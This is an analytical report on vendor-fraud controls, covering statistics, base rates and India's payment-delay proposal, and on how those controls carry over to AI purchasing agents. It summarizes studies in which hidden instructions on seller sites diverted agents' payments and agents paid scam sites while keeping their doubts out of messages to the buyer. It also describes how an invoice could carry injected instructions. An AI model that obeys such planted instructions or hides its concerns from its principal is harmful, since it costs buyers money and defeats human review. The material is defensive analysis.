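ACFE recommends fraud training to get more tips, and states that employees at organizations with training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. The evidence is that 71% of employee whistleblowers worked at organizations with training. But 67% of all organizations in the study trained their employees, so we would expect about 67% of whistleblowers to come from them even if training had no effect. Training may still help, but these figures suggest that the difference is much smaller than a doubling.

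The study also found that active methods, such as surveillance and account reconciliation, uncovered fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as a call from the police. The gap exists partly because a fraud that an active method catches early doesn't continue until the police call, which leaves the slowest cases in the passive group.

### Losses with and without each control

ACFE asked which of 18 controls each organization had when the fraud took place. The table shows the results for eight of them.

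| Control | Organizations with it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 months |
| Data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |
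| Job rotation or compulsory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 months |
| Employee support programs | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 and 12 months |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 months |

For each of the 18 controls, organizations that had it reported a lower median loss than those that didn't, by 37% on average. ACFE's summary accurately describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, but the full report calls management review, data monitoring and surprise audits the "most effective" controls, which the data can't establish.

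The 18 controls don't include segregation of duties or vendor verification, so the study doesn't show whether separating vendor approval from payment, calling vendors back or checking bank accounts reduces losses. Compulsory vacation is the closest to the controls in the previous sections, because it makes another person do the employee's work for a while. Management review could include a review of new vendors, but it covers much more than that.

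### Other reasons for the lower losses

Two of the differences in the table look too large to be caused by the controls themselves. Organizations with a code of conduct had losses half as large, the same difference as for surprise audits, but a written code seems unlikely to have that effect. Losses were 36% lower at organizations with employee support programs, which help staff with personal problems. That is a bigger difference than for an internal audit department. These programs might prevent some thefts by people in financial trouble, but a simpler explanation is that well-run organizations tend to have many such policies and also lose less to fraud for other reasons.

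Companies also tend to use several controls together. A company with data monitoring probably has internal auditors and a hotline too, so the comparison for data monitoring includes some of their effect. For the same reason, a company can't add up the percentages to predict what several controls would save.

Organization size probably isn't the main explanation for the gap between $84,000 and $186,000. Organizations with fewer than 100 employees were less likely to have management review (41%, compared with 79% of larger ones) and data monitoring (17%, compared with 58%). But their median loss was $126,000, compared with $100,000 to $123,000 at larger organizations, and that difference is too small to explain much of the gap.

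The thief's position could matter more. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. An owner who steals may also have decided not to have management reviews. If so, organizations without reviews would have larger losses partly because the people stealing from them held higher positions.

About half of the organizations had data monitoring, but automated monitoring first detected only about 3% of the frauds. Even if all of those were at organizations with data monitoring, it would have first detected only about 6% of the frauds there. Detecting so few frauds would not by itself halve the median loss. Internal auditors may have found others with data tests, and employees may steal less if they know someone is watching, but the study can't separate these effects from the general quality of the organization.

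Because the study includes only discovered frauds, it can also show a difference in losses where none exists. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer five frauds, of $20,000, $50,000, $150,000, $300,000 and $600,000. The first group has no data monitoring and never discovers the two smallest, so its median reported loss is $300,000. The second group has monitoring and discovers all five, so its median is $150,000. Monitoring appears to have halved the losses, even though both groups lost the same amount.

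The error can also make a useful control look harmful. If a control prevents the two smallest frauds, saving $70,000, and companies discover the other three, the median loss rises from $150,000 to $300,000. A study of investigated cases can't include frauds that were prevented, and preventing fraud is the main purpose of checking vendors before the first payment.

After discovering a fraud, 80% of the organizations changed their controls. Examiners expected 98% of these changes to be at least somewhat effective, but the study did not follow the organizations to find out.

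### Audits and comparisons over time

Audits of vendor files avoid one of these problems because they don't start from a known fraud. An auditor can take a sample of all vendors and count those with missing evidence, duplicate records or unconfirmed bank details. The Western Australian audit did this and found that staff at one city rarely confirmed changes with suppliers. A survey of which controls organizations have could miss such a lapse. But the audit can't show how much money proper confirmation would have saved.

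IOFM's podcast recommends three regular audits. One checks whether any one person can create a vendor, approve its invoices and release the money, and another checks what each person's system access actually allows. Debra Richardson, the consultant interviewed, had managed vendor records at a large company for two years before discovering that purchasing staff could edit vendors' contact details. Someone had given them access so they could update fax numbers quickly. Anyone with that access could also have changed the phone number that accounts payable used for callbacks.

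The last audit checks that staff followed every step for recently added or changed vendors. Richardson argues that staff are careful after a fraud but gradually stop being careful as other work takes priority, especially at the end of a month or year. This claim comes from a practitioner's experience rather than measurement, but it fits the Western Australian findings.

A comparison over time can come closer to measuring a control's effect. The nearest example is the UK figures on payee name checks, with purchase scams as the comparison. But banks introduced other measures in the same years, and the figures cover fraud by outsiders who redirect payments, not by employees who invent vendors.

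A large company could run a stronger test by introducing a new control at randomly chosen sites first, so that the two groups of sites would be alike on average apart from the control. Because fraud is uncommon, the test would need many sites. If 5% of sites had a billing scheme each year and the control halved that, the company would need about 900 sites in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to find the frauds equally well in both groups.

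Testing the approval process directly would be easier. Internal auditors could submit 100 invented vendors, with realistic documents, and count how many staff approve. If 30 got through before a change in procedure and 10 afterwards, the company would have good evidence of an improvement without waiting for a theft. The auditors would need some managers to request the vendors and press for quick approval, because a fake vendor without an insider's support is a much easier test than the one Amazon's staff faced.

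## How much does a payee's newness say about the risk of fraud?

Companies check new vendors more closely than old ones, and there are two reasons to do so. First, newness may be evidence of fraud, because a thief often has to add a payee before he can receive money. Second, the first payment is an easy time to check, before the vendor is permanently on the payment list. Checking then can be worthwhile even if new vendors are no more likely to be fraudulent than old ones.

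### The cheapest time to check

Suppose a company adds 100 vendors, one of them fictitious, and each bills once a month for 14 months, about as long as the median billing scheme in ACFE's data. The fictitious vendor receives one of the 100 first payments and 13 of the 1,300 later ones. Both are 1%, so a vendor's first payment is no more likely to be fraudulent than a later one.

The first payment is still the best one to check. Suppose staff have time for 100 reviews, and a review always exposes the fake vendor. If they review every first payment, they stop all 14 false payments. If they pick 100 payments at random, they have about a 65% chance of reviewing at least one of the fake vendor's payments. On average they would stop only five or six of the 14, because some would go out before the vendor was reviewed, and sometimes it would never be reviewed.

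The advantage of checking a vendor early comes from the later payments the check protects. It disappears if the company will pay the vendor only once, since the review must then be worthwhile for that payment alone. It is also smaller for anything staff can't find out yet. Before the first payment, they can ask who owns a bank account but can't judge the quality of a consultant's work.

Checking a vendor early is also easier, because the company is already collecting its details and a vendor waiting for its first payment has good reason to answer questions quickly.

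### Newness as evidence of fraud

To use newness as evidence of fraud, a company needs to know how often fraudulent payments go to new payees and how often honest payments do. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Payee | Fraudulent payments | Honest payments | Total | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | 600 | 608 | 1.3% |
| Established | 2 | 9,390 | 9,392 | 0.02% |
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

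A payment to a new payee is about 60 times as likely to be fraudulent as one to an established payee. Reviewing every payment to a new payee would cover 80% of the frauds but only 6% of the payments.

We can calculate how much newness changes the odds of fraud by dividing the share of frauds that go to new payees by the share of honest payments that do:

odds for a new payee = odds for any payment × (80% ÷ 6%)

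When the payee is new, the odds of fraud rise about thirteenfold, from 10 frauds per 9,990 honest payments to 8 per 600. But the odds start so low that a reviewer checking all 608 payments to new payees would still find 8 frauds, or one in every 76 reviews.

The 80% is also an upper limit, because reviewers may not recognize every fraud the rule covers. If they recognized half of those, the rule would stop four of the ten frauds. Reviewers may also become less careful when nearly all the payments they see are honest, as the nurses did with routine double checks.

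The starting odds of fraud matter as much as how much newness raises them. If fraud were ten times as common and everything else in the example stayed the same, about 12% of the reviews would involve a fraud. The same rule could therefore seem sensible to one company and a nuisance to another, even though newness is equally strong evidence at both.

Reviews can be justified even when few of them involve fraud, if each fraud is expensive. At $10 a review (15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour), the 608 reviews would cost $6,080, or $760 for each fraud covered. That is far less than the FBI's figure of about $123,000 for the average loss per complaint of business email compromise. But it is more than most victims lost in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), which questioned 506 people in the UK who had recently sent money to a fraudster. About 60% of them had lost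 less than £200.

### When fraudsters use established payees

The example assumed that eight of the ten frauds go to new payees. The next table varies that number but keeps honest payments to new payees at 600.

| Frauds that go to new payees | Reviews | Share of reviews that concern a fraud | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 608 | 1.3% | 13 times |
| 5 of 10 | 605 | 0.8% | 8 times |
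| 2 of 10 | 602 | 0.3% | 3 times |

The company does almost the same number of reviews whatever share of frauds goes to new payees, so the reviews are less useful when that share is lower. If only 6% of frauds went to new payees, the same as the share of honest payments that do, newness would not be evidence of fraud.

A rule that staff must review first payments to new vendors could lead thieves to change their methods. A thief who knows about the rule can send a small, plausible invoice first and a large one once the vendor is familiar. An outsider can avoid the review by taking over the mailbox of a vendor the company already pays. Figures from before a company adopts the rule may therefore overstate how many frauds the rule will cover afterwards.

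A company can make the first trick harder by treating a vendor as new until it has received a certain total in payments or has been on file for several months. But the company then has to review more honest vendors, and a patient thief can wait until the fake vendor no longer counts as new.

### Data on first-time payees

Real figures are scarce. The most useful one comes from Verafin's *A Deep Dive Into Wire Fraud and Business Email Compromise*, an undated article by a company that sells fraud detection software to banks. In Verafin's data from more than 3,000 financial institutions, 23% of wire transfers went to payees new to the customer.

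That is almost four times the 6% in the invented example, so newness is much weaker evidence of fraud. If 2,300 of the 10,000 payments went to new payees, including the same eight frauds, only about one review in 290 would involve a fraud. Knowing that a payee was new would multiply the odds of fraud by 3.5 instead of 13. Even if all ten frauds went to new payees, the odds would rise only a little over fourfold.

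Verafin uses the figure to argue that banks create huge numbers of alerts by automatically treating first-time payees as high risk. Verafin sells an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports its point about the number of alerts. The figure may not apply to accounts payable, because people often use wires for rare, large payments such as buying a house, while a company probably pays most of its vendors repeatedly.

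Verafin doesn't give the share of fraudulent wires that went to new payees, which is also needed for the calculation. A bank may have good evidence for treating first-time payees as high risk, but the 23% figure isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Official fraud figures usually don't separate new payees from established ones. The Payment Systems Regulator divides victims' cases by type of fraud and amount lost, and UK Finance's figures on invoice and purchase scams don't make the distinction either.

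The share of fraud that involves a new payee may depend on whether a bank counts victims, payments or money. Nearly six in ten victims in the regulator's data had fallen for a purchase fraud, in which the buyer has often never paid the seller before. But 15% reported an investment fraud and 12% a romance fraud, and both can involve many payments to the same person, only the first of which goes to a new payee. A bank might therefore find that nearly all victims had paid someone new, but that a much lower share of the payments or money had gone to new payees.

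The results also depend on whose payment history is used to decide that a payee is new. Verafin recommends checking whether the recipient has a trusted history at other institutions. A plumber who is new to one household may have received payments from hundreds of others for years, and a bank that could see those payments would have less reason to suspect fraud.

This information can also count against a payee. For example, in the FBI's Oregon case, the receiving bank already had a warning about the account. But a long history at other banks doesn't guarantee that a payee is safe. The Oregon account belonged to a scam victim, so it could have been used legitimately before the scam.

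### India's proposed one-hour delay

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed holding some transfers for an hour so that customers could cancel them. Whether a transfer was held would depend partly on the payee.

The delay would have applied to authorised push payments, which are transfers that customers make themselves, even if a fraudster tricked them into doing so. It would have covered transfers of 10,000 rupees (roughly $100) or more by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships. Customers could have avoided it by adding a payee to a trusted list or by exempting a single urgent payment. Merchant payments, recurring payments and checks would have been exempt.

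Some press reports wrongly describe the RBI's proposed one-hour delay as a rule about new payees. Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* applies the delay to transfers "to new payees", and Rediff's *How RBI Plans To Protect Your Money From Scams* (2026) says it was particularly for new or unverified payees. The RBI's paper has no such condition. A customer who had paid the same landlord every month for ten years would still have to wait an hour, unless the landlord was on the list or the rent was a recurring payment.

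The rule therefore depended on what the customer had declared about a payee, not on whether the customer had paid that payee before. The paper describes measures in other countries that select payments differently.

| Country | Which payments the measure selects |
|---|---|
| India (April proposal) | Transfers of 10,000 rupees or more, except to merchants and trusted payees |
| Singapore | First transfers to a new payee, and transfers after risky changes such as setting up banking on a new device |
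| Sweden | Payments to new payees, and unusually large or unusual payments, with details left to each bank |
| United Kingdom | Payments that the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect |

#### Why merchants were exempt

The Reserve Bank of India gives two reasons for treating merchants differently. Banks and payment aggregators (firms that process payments for merchants) ordinarily check merchants before they can accept electronic payments. Payment networks also typically offer chargebacks, which let customers dispute a payment and perhaps get their money back. Transfers between bank accounts have no comparable protection.

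A customer's first purchase from an unknown shop would have gone through immediately, while a transfer to an old friend might have waited an hour. The purchase would have been exempt from the delay because someone else had already checked the shop and the customer had a way to recover the money, regardless of how familiar the shop was. The exemption depends on those protections, however, and a dishonest seller who passed the merchant checks would have benefited from it too.

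#### Amounts and trusted payees

The proposal's threshold may have done more than its list of trusted payees to select costly frauds. According to figures from India's cybercrime reporting portal, payments above 10,000 rupees make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money. A threshold of 50,000 rupees would still cover nearly 92% of it.

A company could review only those payments to new payees that are above a threshold. Suppose the ten frauds in the invented example follow the Indian pattern, for new and existing payees alike, and a fifth of the honest payments to new payees are above the threshold. The number of reviews would fall from 608 to about 124, and about four of those, or 3%, would involve fraud. The rule would cover fewer than half of the frauds but almost 80% of the money involved. A thief could respond by splitting a large payment into small ones, as some employees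 do to stay under approval limits.

The paper acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the list of trusted payees. Exempting a single payment would let the fraudster receive that sum without delay, but adding the fraudster to the list would also remove the delay from every later payment. The central bank asked for views on whether customers should be able to exempt payments, payees or both.

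#### The November draft

The central bank's draft rules, published on 23 November 2026, omit the one-hour delay, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The delay never took effect, so there are no results to show how well it would have picked out fraudulent payments.

The draft would let customers set their own limits, including a maximum amount for each payee. Customers could also name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person didn't approve a transfer within an hour, the bank would cancel it. In April, the central bank had suggested making a similar check compulsory for people aged 70 and over and for people with disabilities, but the draft makes it voluntary and open to everyone. Merchant payments are again exempt, as are transfers through UPI, India's instant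 payment system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

The central bank is accepting comments on these draft measures until 14 December, and MK's *RBI draft* gives 1 July 2027 as their proposed start date.

### Frauds that newness misses

A rule that reviews only new payees can't catch an established vendor that becomes dishonest, like the law firm that overbilled the chain of opticians. To catch that fraud, the chain needed someone independent to compare the law firm's later bills with the work it had done.

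Whether the rule catches a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details depends on how the system identifies payees. A system that identifies them by account number would treat the next payment as one to a new payee, while a system that goes by name would not. A company's payments could pass through both kinds of system, so its bank might raise an alert that accounts payable dismisses because the supplier's name is familiar.

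Recognizing payees by account number closes part of this gap, but it flags only the first payment to a new account. Rimasauskas collected more than $120 million over about two years. If the companies had accepted the first transfer to each of his accounts, later transfers to it would have looked routine. This check also fails if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's existing bank account, because the account number is the same.

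The rule also misses a fictitious vendor after a single mistaken approval, because the vendor then counts as an established payee and its later payments are exempt from review.

An approver may take a vendor's payment history as a sign that it is honest. Several months of payments without a complaint are good evidence that the vendor is not an impostor posing as a real supplier, because the real supplier would have asked for its money. They are much weaker evidence that the vendor is not a shell company, because that fraud leaves no real supplier unpaid.

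ACFE's median of 14 months suggests that about half of fake vendors would still have a clean record after that time, as would nearly all honest vendors. If five of 1,000 new vendors were fictitious, two or three of them would still be on the list 14 months later, so a clean record would lower the risk for each remaining vendor only from about 0.5% to 0.25%. The real reduction may be smaller, because ACFE's median leaves out schemes that were never discovered.

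## Which vendor controls carry over to purchases by an AI agent?

An AI purchasing agent can find a seller, place an order and pay, tasks that a company's purchasing process gives to different people. Payment companies have mostly responded by letting buyers limit where and how much an agent can spend. These limits work much like a list of approved vendors, and someone still has to decide which merchants belong on it.

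### How agent payment systems treat merchants

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has the most detailed public rules for purchases by AI agents. The buyer authorizes a purchase by signing a digital record called a mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a buyer who is present approves the final cart. If the buyer will be away, they approve conditions in advance, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and the agent completes the purchase later.

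The conditions can include a list of allowed merchants. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the part of the specification that covers payments, adds price ranges, total budgets and limits on repeat payments. Ordinary software checks each purchase against the conditions, so they still apply if a scammer has fooled the agent's language model. But the merchant list is optional, so a buyer could set only a budget.

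AP2 has several ways to bring an absent buyer back before payment. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can ask for confirmation, and the card issuer can require an extra security check, as it can for any online purchase. None of these checks depends on whether the buyer has paid the merchant before. To add a new-merchant rule, a buyer could list every merchant they already use and have the agent's app ask about any other.

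Mastercard has released a similar system, Verifiable Intent, as open source and plans to connect it to Agent Pay, its service for agent purchases. An individual's draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists the limits a buyer can set in Verifiable Intent, including allowed merchants, allowed payees, amounts and budgets. According to Mastercard, retailers can use the system to judge whether an agent's purchase needs further confirmation. This is useful when an honest retailer receives a strange order, but a dishonest retailer has no reason to ask for confirmation.

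Other systems tie each payment to one merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses payment tokens limited to a particular merchant, amount, currency and checkout session, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). Basis Theory connects developers to payment providers it labels "vic", "agentpay" and "stripe", apparently the services of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. Its *Agentic Payments Implementation* shows developers how to create an allowance for one merchant and verify the customer where the payment system requires it. It also offers open allowances, for which the developer must name the merchant at each payment, according to Basis Theory's *Payment Credentials*.

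A token that works at only one merchant protects well against theft of the token, but it doesn't help if that merchant is fraudulent, because the token allows payments to it.

#### Who has checked the merchant

AP2 gives duties to the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the provider of the buyer's payment details, and the screen on which the buyer gives consent. None of the listed duties is to check whether the merchant is honest. The related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the shopping platform to verify the merchant's digital signature before showing the buyer a checkout. The signature is evidence of who sent the checkout, but a scammer can sign one too.

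The IETF draft *AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), also an individual's proposal, argues that agents can't distinguish a merchant with a verified identity from one that has only published an address for agents to use. It also points out that without a managed directory, nobody can stop agents from seeing a merchant that has been suspended for fraud. The draft may emphasize these problems because it proposes a remedy for both, but AP2's rules don't contradict its claims.

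For now, the main check on an unfamiliar merchant is probably the one a payment processor makes before letting the merchant take cards. The buyer normally doesn't see the evidence or the result of that check.

There is also little experience to learn from. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) had to build their own system to test AP2's security because no complete public one existed. They concluded that a purchase with valid signatures can still differ from what the buyer wanted if someone manipulated the information the agent relied on.

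### How agents choose among unfamiliar sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market to see how agents shop. Each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included everything they had asked for, and a good agent would find the cheapest offer that did.

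The agents were poor at comparing offers. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never chose the third. A dishonest seller in a market like this might win sales just by answering quickly. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

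The researchers also had some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the manipulative business. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better. Every business was new to every agent, so the experiment can't show whether agents are safer with familiar sellers.

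More recently, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites for *ScamWorld* and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. They also built 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They counted an agent as deceived if it paid, submitted the requested details or took any other final step the scam required.

The six models failed in 11% to 35% of tasks on the scam sites. They went ahead in 28% of scams involving payments but only 2% of those involving requests for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In one task, an agent questioned paying a private owner a $150 deposit that would not count toward the rent, but then paid it.

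When told to look around a site and judge whether it was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. But they rarely investigated while shopping. Of the 492 attempts in which a model was deceived, only 13 included opening an "About", terms, reviews or contact page after the main warning sign appeared.

Several of the six models were smaller and cheaper, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, so the rates may overstate the risk with the best agents. The researchers also made sure a warning sign appeared before the final step. A real shop that takes the money and sends nothing might show no warning sign, which would make it harder to catch.

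### Agents in accounts payable

In a company, an agent could also create vendor records or pay invoices. The usual division of duties suggests that no single agent should do both. An agent has no use for the money, but an outsider could hide instructions in an invoice telling the agent to add a vendor and pay it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks. If the agent that pays invoices can't edit the vendor file, the invoice can at worst cause a payment to a vendor already on file.

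Splitting the work between two agents adds little protection if both are copies of the same model and read the same forged documents, because they will probably make many of the same mistakes. Using different models could help somewhat. On 105 tasks in *ScamWorld*, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions about whether to go ahead.

The company should also have different people control the agent that adds vendors and the agent that pays them, with separate logins and access rights. At Amazon, Kayricka Wortham's subordinates entered the vendors she gave them without knowing they were fake. A manager who writes the instructions for both agents would have at least as much power, and an agent might be less likely than an employee to tell a colleague what it was asked to do.

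*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal by the identity company ChainIT, would let an agent act alone when it pays an approved party a normal amount for a normal kind of transaction. A person with independent authority would have to approve the exact payment if the payee is new, the destination has changed, the amount is unusually high or the payment is irreversible. This is similar to the new-merchant rule but also covers changed bank details. ChainIT sells the technology and gives no results from companies that use it.

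Unlike most vendor files, the proposal limits each approval of a new payee to one payment. The payee isn't added to the agent's standing permissions, so a mistaken approval costs the company only that payment. In the advertising agency case, a single false vendor record allowed two years of payments.

### Comparing the controls

The table compares the main vendor controls with their closest equivalents when an agent shops for a household.

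| Control in accounts payable | Equivalent for an agent's purchase | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Another department requests the vendor | The buyer asks for the item | Partly, because the agent often picks the merchant |
| A second person approves the vendor | The buyer approves the merchant | Yes, if the buyer has independent evidence |
| Search of existing vendor records | Comparison with merchants the buyer has paid | Yes, and software can do it |
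| Tax number and company register | The payment processor's checks | Partly, because the buyer can't see them |
| Comparison with employee records | None | No |
| Callback | Going to the brand's known website or app | Yes for known brands, but not for unknown shops |
| Payee name check | The same check | Only for bank transfers |
| Three-way match | Comparing the order, delivery and charge | Yes, but usually after payment |

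The last row shows a big difference in when the buyer pays. A company often receives the goods before it pays, so it can refuse an invoice if nothing arrived. A consumer usually pays an online shop first, so comparing the order with the delivery can support a dispute but can't stop the payment. This makes the check before a first purchase more important.

### Reasons to carry the controls over

A person who must approve an agent's proposed purchase can catch mistakes that the agent can't see. In *ScamWorld*, deceived agents that voiced a concern usually justified going ahead by citing the buyer's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission for unexpected fees. The buyer knows what the request meant, and someone who set a $200 limit for a rental would probably not accept a separate $150 deposit to a stranger just because it was under the limit.

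A first purchase can also create a lasting permission, as adding a vendor to the master file does. The agent might save the merchant or agree to a monthly subscription. In *ScamWorld*, 26% of subscription scams succeeded against the models. AP2 also allows repeat payments. One of its examples permits monthly payments for a year, so a few minutes spent reviewing the first payment could prevent eleven more.

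Under the new-merchant rule, approving a merchant also allows the agent to make later purchases from it without review. The first review should therefore be careful enough to justify that permission, or the permission should be narrow.

Stopping a payment is also easier than getting the money back. This matters most for bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments, which the buyer may be unable to reverse.

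### Reasons not to

Consumers buy from new merchants far more often than companies add vendors. A company might pay the same 500 suppliers every month, while a household might buy a gift, a spare part and concert tickets from three merchants it will never use again, so a new merchant is a weaker sign of fraud for a household. Approving a merchant for future purchases is also less useful when there won't be a second purchase.

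The sums are smaller too. Preventing one typical billing scheme can save enough money to cover years of callbacks, but a fake shop might cost a household only $50. A ten-minute review of each new merchant is a poor use of time if only one in several hundred is fraudulent.

Card payments have protections that vendor payments often lack. The buyer can usually dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and a payment processor has normally checked the merchant. The Reserve Bank of India gave these reasons for exempting merchants from its proposed delay. However, these protections depend on the payment method, so an agent that pays a "shop" by bank transfer may have neither.

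It is also not yet clear how disputes will work when an agent made the purchase. Under AP2, card networks would compare the buyer's signed mandate with the facts of the dispute, but AP2 leaves the details to others. EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has proposed a shared record of what the buyer allowed an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. This record should help a buyer whose agent exceeded its permission, but it could hurt a buyer who approved a bad purchase after a quick glance, since the seller would have proof of the approval. It shouldn't affect a claim that the goods never arrived.

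The biggest difference is that an employee may steal for personal gain, while a household's AI agent has no personal use for the money. Much of the control system in accounts payable guards against employee theft, and applying those controls to an agent, such as by comparing merchants with payroll records or requiring it to take a vacation, would be pointless. The agent is more like an honest clerk who receives a convincing email from a stranger, so the controls to copy are those against outsiders, especially independent confirmation of who is asking for money and where it will go.

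### What a human reviewer adds

A buyer who approves a purchase may see very little. In AP2's documentation, the example data for a confirmation screen has a merchant's name ("Generic Merchant"), a total of $150, and one item, an adult Holland Lop rabbit. The buyer can tell whether they wanted a rabbit and whether $150 is too much, but not whether Generic Merchant has any rabbits to sell.

Asking the buyer to approve a purchase from a new merchant is equivalent to checking the business reason for a new vendor, which the buyer is best placed to do. But a vendor team would also check the company's registration, bank account and contact details. A buyer who taps "approve" has checked none of these, even though the record will show that a person reviewed the purchase.

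The buyer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. In 220 of the 492 failures in *ScamWorld*, the agent had identified a specific risk before going ahead. In 164 cases, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but not in any of its messages. A buyer who read only the messages would have approved the purchase without knowing the agent had doubts, so the approval would not have been an independent check.

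AP2 deals with part of this problem by requiring ordinary software, not a language model, to display the purchase and collect the buyer's consent. That should prevent the agent from showing one price and paying another. But the buyer is still shown a purchase the agent assembled, from a merchant the agent chose, under a name the merchant gave itself.

*ScamWorld* had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have caught the scams the agents missed. A person who sees only a name and a price would probably do worse than an agent that has read the whole site.

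#### A more useful screen

A scam that Wu and colleagues describe shows how review could be improved. In 2026, the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels led to a fake store using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The link passed through one website to another with an address ending in ".shop", where the television cost A$124.25. The real ALDI in Australia uses aldi.com.au and didn't sell such a television.

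A basic approval screen would show "ALDI", a television and a reasonable price. Many buyers would approve the purchase, and the familiar name would make them more confident. They would be far more likely to stop if the screen also showed that they normally buy from aldi.com.au, that this shop has a different web address, and that the agent found it through an advertisement.

A reviewer would benefit most from these facts:

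- The shop's exact web address, how old it is, and how the agent found it.
- The name of the company or person who will receive the money, and the country they are in.
- The payment method, and whether the buyer can dispute the charge.
- The full price, with any deposit, fee or subscription shown separately.
- Any concern that appeared in the agent's reasoning, even if the agent decided to go ahead.
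- Any check that software tried and could not complete.

Software separate from the agent should collect as much of this information as possible. If the agent looks up the merchant and writes the report itself, a site that has fooled the agent can also influence the report.

### What software could check first

Software can compare a merchant's web address with those of shops the buyer already uses, and flag a familiar shop name that appears at an unfamiliar address. It can also enforce a budget, refuse irreversible payment methods, and detect that a one-time purchase has turned into a subscription. These checks take seconds and don't depend on the buyer's patience.

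Lists of known scam sites are useful, but they are incomplete and could easily miss a new one. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing websites and takes an average of 4.5 days to do so.

Asking a second model directly whether a site is a scam looks more promising. In *ScamWorld*, models asked to judge sites caught 88% to 100% of the scams and wrongly flagged 0% to 9% of the legitimate sites. The false alarm rate averaged about 4%, which would mean about five false alarms a year for a household that encounters 120 new merchants. The real number could be higher, since the test had only 53 legitimate sites and some small honest shops have badly made websites.

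A simpler measure is to warn the shopping agent. For three of the models, the researchers added one sentence to the buyer's request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The share of tasks in which the agents were deceived fell by 24 percentage points, while the share of tasks they completed on legitimate sites fell by only three. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

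Software can't check terms that a merchant doesn't publish. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether merchants' websites contain enough information for an agent to follow a buyer's instructions. At four large merchants, the published terms weren't enough to confirm that any purchase met the buyer's conditions. One resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent with a strict budget couldn't tell whether the stay was affordable. In a broader test of 330 online stores, the full price was clear at only 18.

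An agent may have to ask the buyer about an honest merchant because the total or the refund terms are unclear. Some sites also block agents that identify themselves. Researchers tried two automated visitors on 555 merchant sites, and neither could read the home pages of 105 of them. Among retail sites, 29% were unreadable. If a rule treated every failed check as a sign of fraud, the agent would have to ask the buyer about many ordinary shops.

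### What counts as a new merchant

The new-merchant rule needs a way to recognize a merchant the buyer has paid before. The result depends on which detail the software compares.

| Detail compared | What it could wrongly treat as familiar | What it could wrongly treat as new |
|---|---|---|
| Shop name | A fake shop with a known brand's name | A known shop that changes its name |
| Web domain | A new seller on a familiar marketplace | A known shop's website in another country |
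| Legal entity | A known company with new, dishonest owners | A known shop that moves to a new company |
| Receiving account | A new shop that uses the same payment processor | A known shop that changes banks |

The shop's name is the weakest way to identify a merchant because anyone can copy it. The fake ALDI store would have passed as familiar for any household that shops at ALDI. Checking the web domain would have exposed the fake, but a domain does little to identify the seller on a marketplace where thousands of independent sellers share one website.

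In AP2, a merchant has an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. The identifier is supposed to be unique, which could solve the problem if a trustworthy organization issued it. If merchants can choose their own, a scammer can take a new one after each complaint. AP2's example list of allowed payees gives only a name and a website.

Under a safer definition, a merchant would count as familiar only if both the web domain and the company that receives the money match an earlier purchase that the buyer received and didn't dispute. On a marketplace, the individual seller would have to match as well. This would cause some unnecessary reviews when an honest shop reorganizes, but a thief would have to do much more than copy a name.

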